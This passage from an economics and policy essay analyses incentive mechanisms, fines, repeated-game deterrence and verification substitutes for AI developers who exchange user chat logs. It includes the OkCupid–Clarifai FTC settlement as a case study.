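The manager of a log exchange could use the same idea to run the arrangement described earlier, in which developers share only the logs of tasks at which both their models fail. Each developer would privately give the manager a list of the tasks its model fails at, and a developer that left a task out would get no help with it. Both developers would have to trust the manager to keep the lists secret, and a developer would still have reason to hide a weakness if it valued secrecy more than the logs.

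### Why hiding records doesn't pay under the equal-gain contract

Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove a stronger result for the equal-gain contract, which improves every firm's precision by the same percentage. The contract is strategyproof against hiding records, meaning that no firm gains by it, whatever the others declare. This holds even though a firm can still train on the records it hides, while its rivals cannot. The researchers assume that each firm sends a copy of the records it declares to a trusted central pool, which then distributes them. The proof also requires a concave precision curve, on which each additional record adds less precision than the one before.

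The earlier 60/40 example, with precision n/(n + 50), illustrates the proof. Suppose the larger developer declares only 50 of its 60 units. It still receives all 40 of its rival's units, so its precision is the same as if it had told the truth. But because it appears to start with less data, the exchange appears to multiply its precision by 1.29 instead of 1.22. The contract has to give the smaller developer the same improvement, which takes 27 units instead of 19. The larger developer's profit drops from 36.7 to 35.9. On any concave curve, a given amount of new data raises precision by a larger percentage when the starting dataset is smaller, so understating always helps the rival in this way.

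If instead the smaller developer hides 10 of its 40 units, it receives about 10 units instead of 19, and its profit falls from 24.4 to 21.7. The general argument for a smaller firm has two steps:

1. For any lie, there is a scaled-down version of the honest contract that gives the liar exactly as much data as the lie does. The liar's rivals get no more data under this version than under the lie, so the liar earns at least as much.
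2. Scaling the honest contract back up to full size raises the liar's profit further. Telling the truth is therefore at least as good as the lie.

The accuracy curves measured on hotel bookings were not perfectly concave, so the theorem didn't strictly apply to them. The researchers searched for profitable lies and found only small gains. A firm that lied while the others were honest never gained more than 0.04%. When two firms lied at once, the largest gain was 1.4%, in a market of ten very unequal firms.

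The contract is much weaker against a developer that declares more records than it has. Colin-Mourre and colleagues rule this out because a firm has to deliver what it declares, though they acknowledge that other ways of running the contract might not offer this protection. But an AI developer could have a model write the missing conversations. Suppose the smaller developer adds 20 invented units to its real 40, and that these neither help nor harm anyone who trains on them. The two developers now appear equal, so each receives everything the other declared. The smaller one's profit rises from 24.4 to 33.3 (37%), while the larger one's falls from 36.7 to 33.3. To prevent this, the pool would have to check the content of the records, which is much of what a verification body would do.

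### Testing what arrives

Statistical tests could do some of that checking. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) proposes rewarding each party according to how well its data match everyone else's. In the paper's experiments, adding fabricated data always lowered a party's reward if the others were honest. When the rewards were based on standard statistical tests instead, at least one way of fabricating data raised the party's reward. But the experiments include groups of 20 and 100 parties, and an exchange between AI developers might have only two. A mismatch between two sets of records doesn't show which developer cheated, or whether their users just ask for different things.

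*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) examines a buyer who chooses among sellers partly by the quality they claim. Sellers gain by exaggerating unless the buyer tests the data on delivery and cancels the contract if the quality is lower than claimed. With a perfect test, no seller gains by lying. A simple test that estimates quality from the delivered data can reject honest sellers too often.

Cancelling is less effective in a swap, because A already has B's logs by the time B discovers that A's are poor. The developers could exchange their logs in, say, twenty equal instalments and stop after a bad one, so that neither could lose more than a twentieth of its contribution. This needs no outside body, and it would deter developers from sending poor or corrupted records better than it would deter them from withholding records.

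### Fines for distorted contributions

In joint training, a dishonest developer can add random noise to the model changes it sends. It knows what it added, so it can subtract the noise from the combined result. Its rivals can't, so they end up with a worse model.

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analyses firms that each want an accurate model for themselves and inaccurate ones for their rivals. As long as a firm gives any weight to its rivals' contributions, the rivals gain by distorting them more. The paper proves that no equilibrium exists in which every firm's distortion is limited, so cooperation fails.

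The result is less bad if firms can't send wildly implausible numbers. Suppose three developers each estimate a quantity with an expected squared error of 1. If they share their estimates honestly and average them, the error falls to 0.33. If each instead adds as much noise to the estimate it shares as the estimate already contains, and gives extra weight to its own data to protect itself from the others' noise, the error is 0.50, which is still lower than if each worked alone.

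Dorner and colleagues propose a fine proportional to the squared distance between a firm's contribution and the average, with the money going to the other firms. Suppose three developers send 16, 10 and 10 for one of the numbers in a model. The average is 12, so the squared distances are 16, 4 and 4. At $1 per unit, and with each fine divided equally between the other two developers, the one that sent 16 pays $12 on balance and the others receive $6 each. Honest firms also pay and receive small amounts by chance, but these average out to zero. With *N* firms, honesty is an equilibrium if the fine per unit, *C*, satisfies

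C > 1/[(N − 1)² − 1]

where *C* is measured relative to what a firm gains from its rivals' errors. For three firms, *C* has to exceed 1/3. For two, no fine is large enough. The average of two contributions lies halfway between them, so both firms are equally far from it, and their fines cancel out. This scheme therefore can't support the simplest exchange, between two developers, unless a third party supplies an independent contribution.

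In simulations with handwritten characters and Twitter posts, participants profited most from adding almost no noise when fines were large enough. In the handwriting test, 90% of honest participants paid less than a seventh of the damage that heavy noise did to the model. Taking the median of contributions, a common defence against bad data, did not remove the incentive to cheat, because participants could do the same damage by adding more noise.

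The fines also penalise honest firms with unusual data. A developer whose users mostly write legal letters would look suspicious next to two developers whose users mostly write code, even though its records would add the most variety. Dorner and colleagues warn that such firms might decline to take part, and that a large enough group of colluding firms could move the average towards its own false contributions.

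The paper also describes a version without payments, in which the coordinator sends less accurate results to firms whose contributions look suspicious. Earlier drafts had an error in this part, found when someone tried to use a language model to convert the proofs into a form that a computer can check. A firm that ignored the coordinator's results could send unlimited noise without being punished. The remedy works only on developers that want at least some benefit from the joint model.

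### Paying for contributions with accuracy

A developer can also be honest but contribute as little as possible. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) assume that each record costs its owner something to produce. If every participant receives a model trained on all the data, only the participant with the lowest cost per record contributes any, and it contributes no more than it would have collected for itself.

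Suppose accuracy is 0.95 − 2/√m, where *m* is the number of records, and collecting each record costs a developer as much as a 0.001 gain in accuracy is worth to it. Working alone, a developer collects 100 records and gets 75% accuracy. Two such developers that share all their records unconditionally still collect only 100 in total, so users get the same 75%.

The remedy is to tie the accuracy of the model each developer receives to how much data it contributes. A developer that contributes up to 100 records gets back only the model it could have trained itself. Each further record adds accuracy worth slightly more than the record's cost, until the developer receives the full joint model. In this example, each of the two developers contributes 200 records and gets 85% accuracy. The coordinator has to be able to give a developer a less accurate model, but in equilibrium it never does.

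Each developer's additional costs cancel out its gain, so users get all the benefit. This is attractive for a regulator but leaves developers almost indifferent about joining, and a modest legal bill would keep them out. AI developers already produce logs as a by-product, so their costs would come from obtaining consent and cleaning records. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all records are equally valuable and that the coordinator is honest. They acknowledge that if privacy rules prevented the coordinator from inspecting the data, it would need another way to verify that participants weren't sending fakes.

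### When breaking a promise to users pays

Suppose a developer has promised to use a rival's chats only for training and is considering using them to choose advertisements. The theory of repeated games gives a condition under which it will keep its promise with nobody checking:

g ≤ δpL/(1 − δ)

Here *g* is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, and *p* is the probability that users find out. If they do, the developer loses *L* in every later period. The discount factor δ is what a dollar in the next period is worth today. Those losses therefore total δL/(1 − δ) in today's dollars, and the expected loss is *p*δL/(1 − δ).

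| Probability that users find out | Largest gain the threat can deter (δ = 0.9, L = 1) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 50% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 0.45 |

If users are certain to find out, the developer keeps its promise even when breaking it would bring a gain worth nine periods of losses, but if the chance is 5%, it breaks the promise for a gain worth half a period of losses. The same limit applies if the developer breaks its promise in every period until someone catches it, with *g* as the gain per period.

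*L* depends on what the developer would lose. Suppose users who feel betrayed stop opting in but keep using the assistant, so that only the exchange ends. In the earlier 60/40 example with quantity competition, full pooling raised the larger developer's profit by 14 per period and the smaller one's by 245. With a 5% chance of discovery, the threat of losing the exchange deters the larger developer from breaking its promises only if it would gain less than 6.3 by doing so, which is 0.7% of one period's profit. For the smaller developer, the threshold is 110. The larger developer therefore has less reason to keep its promises, because it benefits less from the exchange. If many users left the assistant altogether, *L* would be much larger for both.

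The threat of discovery can deter a breach even if discovery comes late. If evidence of a single breach survives, and each later period brings another 5% chance that someone finds it, the largest gain that the threat can outweigh rises from 0.45 to 3.1. Requiring developers to keep unalterable records of who opened which chats would therefore discourage breaches even if nobody read those records for years.

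False accusations have the opposite effect. If chats leak and users can't tell which company was responsible, users may punish both. Suppose an honest developer has a 3% chance per period of losing its users' trust through no fault of its own, compared with 5% for a dishonest one. The threat of losing trust can then deter dishonesty only if the gain from it is no more than 0.14, because honesty does little to protect the developer's reputation.

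### A breach that took years to surface

In September 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, nearly 3 million of its users' photos along with location and demographic data. No formal contract restricted what Clarifai could do with them, according to ID Tech Wire (2026). Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* explains that an OkCupid founder had invested in Clarifai and that OkCupid's privacy notice did not disclose the transfer. The public learned of the transfer in 2019 from *The New York Times*. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation that year, alleging that OkCupid had broken its privacy promises, and settled the case in March 2026.

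The order bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). Global Dating Insights reports that the companies admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, because the FTC cannot impose one for this type of violation. Many earlier privacy settlements required more than this one, which includes neither a continuing compliance programme nor notice to the people affected, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026).

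The agency did not accuse Clarifai of anything. In April 2026, more than eleven years after the transfer, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos, and it told a member of Congress's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them (The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*). Users have to take the company's word for both deletions.

At a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a loss that begins eleven and a half years after a breach counts only 30% as much as one that begins at once. One case can't show how often companies get away with breaches, since undiscovered breaches leave no public record. The recipient wasn't a competitor, and the founder's investment gave OkCupid an unusual motive. But an American AI developer that broke a similar promise for the first time might face little more from the FTC than an order to stop. Its users would have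 to rely on other forms of pressure.

### Substitutes for a verification body

Developers might try to make their promises credible without creating a new institution. They can make a breach harder to commit, more likely to be discovered, or more damaging to the developer that is caught.

| Substitute | Promises it helps to enforce | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Any, but only after a breach becomes public | Journalists, researchers and users |
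| Contract penalties | Honest contributions, limits on use, no onward transfer | The other developer, then a court or arbitrator |
| Private lawsuits | Compensation for breaches that users can prove | A court, using documents it orders the developer to produce |
| Regulators | Valid consent, limits on use, deletion | Public officials, usually after a complaint |
| Whistleblowers | Limits on use, deletion, honest contributions | Employees, then whoever investigates their reports |
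| Planted marker records | No onward transfer, no use for prices or advertisements | The developer that sent the records |
| Secure hardware | Limits on use, deletion of raw chats | The chip maker and whoever reviews the software |
| Joint training without exchange | No copies of chats at the rival | Whoever combines the contributions |

For a penalty alone to deter a breach, it must be at least the gain from the breach divided by the chance of discovery. If that chance is 5%, the penalty must be at least twenty times the gain. But courts in many countries refuse to enforce penalties that far exceed the harm.

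The other developer may also not want to enforce the contract. If it finds that its partner has misused shared chats, it may prefer a quiet payment, because publicity could stop its own users from opting in as well. The fixed sum for any proven breach, suggested earlier, would reduce this problem because users could claim it themselves. At $100 each, a million users could claim $100 million, but if the breach had a 5% chance of being discovered, the developer that misused the chats would expect to pay only $5 million. Terms of service that require individual arbitration can also make a joint claim impossible.

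European data protection authorities can already check whether developers keep their promises, since they can inspect a company's records and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. But they also supervise every other industry and would rarely examine a log exchange unless someone complained.

Employees are better placed to notice a breach. If 20 people know that their company is using a rival's chats for advertising, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With δ = 0.9 and L = 1, that would deter a breach with a gain of up to 5.8. But real employees influence one another, and many own shares in the company. Developers also increasingly use AI agents to sort data, so fewer people may know what happens to the chats. A report is useful only if someone outside the company can investigate it.

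A sender can plant marker records, which are conversations from a few invented users, among the real ones. If one record in a thousand is a marker and the recipient passes 10,000 records to another company, about ten of them will be markers. The sender might then detect the transfer by prompting the other company's model for the invented details. To test for misuse in advertising, the sender could open an account with the recipient in an invented user's name and see whether that user's chats about joint pain lead to advertisements for joint supplements.

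These tests need no new institution, but a recipient may recognise the markers, and a negative result proves little, as with the invented phrase that a user might put into a chat. A company that uses its own invented records to accuse a competitor would also need someone neutral to confirm the result. The markers cannot be used to check what the sender does with the chats it receives.

Researchers could use a similar method to check that users aren't penalised for refusing consent. They would open matching accounts, opt in with half of them, and compare the limits and answers each group gets.

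Some chips can process encrypted data without letting even the machine's owner read it, and can produce a signed statement of which program ran. Developers could use them to train on shared chats without giving engineers access. This would prevent many breaches rather than punish them afterwards. But the statement only identifies the program, so somebody still has to check that the program doesn't save copies of the chats or build advertising profiles. Users would also have to trust the chip maker, and attacks on such chips have succeeded before.

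Joint training gives the rival no chats to copy, which protects both the users who wrote them and the people mentioned in them. But the developer can still use the finished model for purposes users never agreed to. Dorner and colleagues' results also suggest that competitors would distort their contributions unless a coordinator fined them.

Most of these substitutes therefore depend at some point on an outsider whom both developers and users trust. That outsider could inspect at random instead of watching everything. To deter a gain of 3 when δ = 0.9 and L = 1, the chance of discovery has to be at least one in three. If an inspection uncovers an existing breach 80% of the time, inspecting in about 42% of periods is enough. But an inspector that depends on the two developers for its fees would gain by overlooking a breach, and users would find that no easier to detect than the breach itself.
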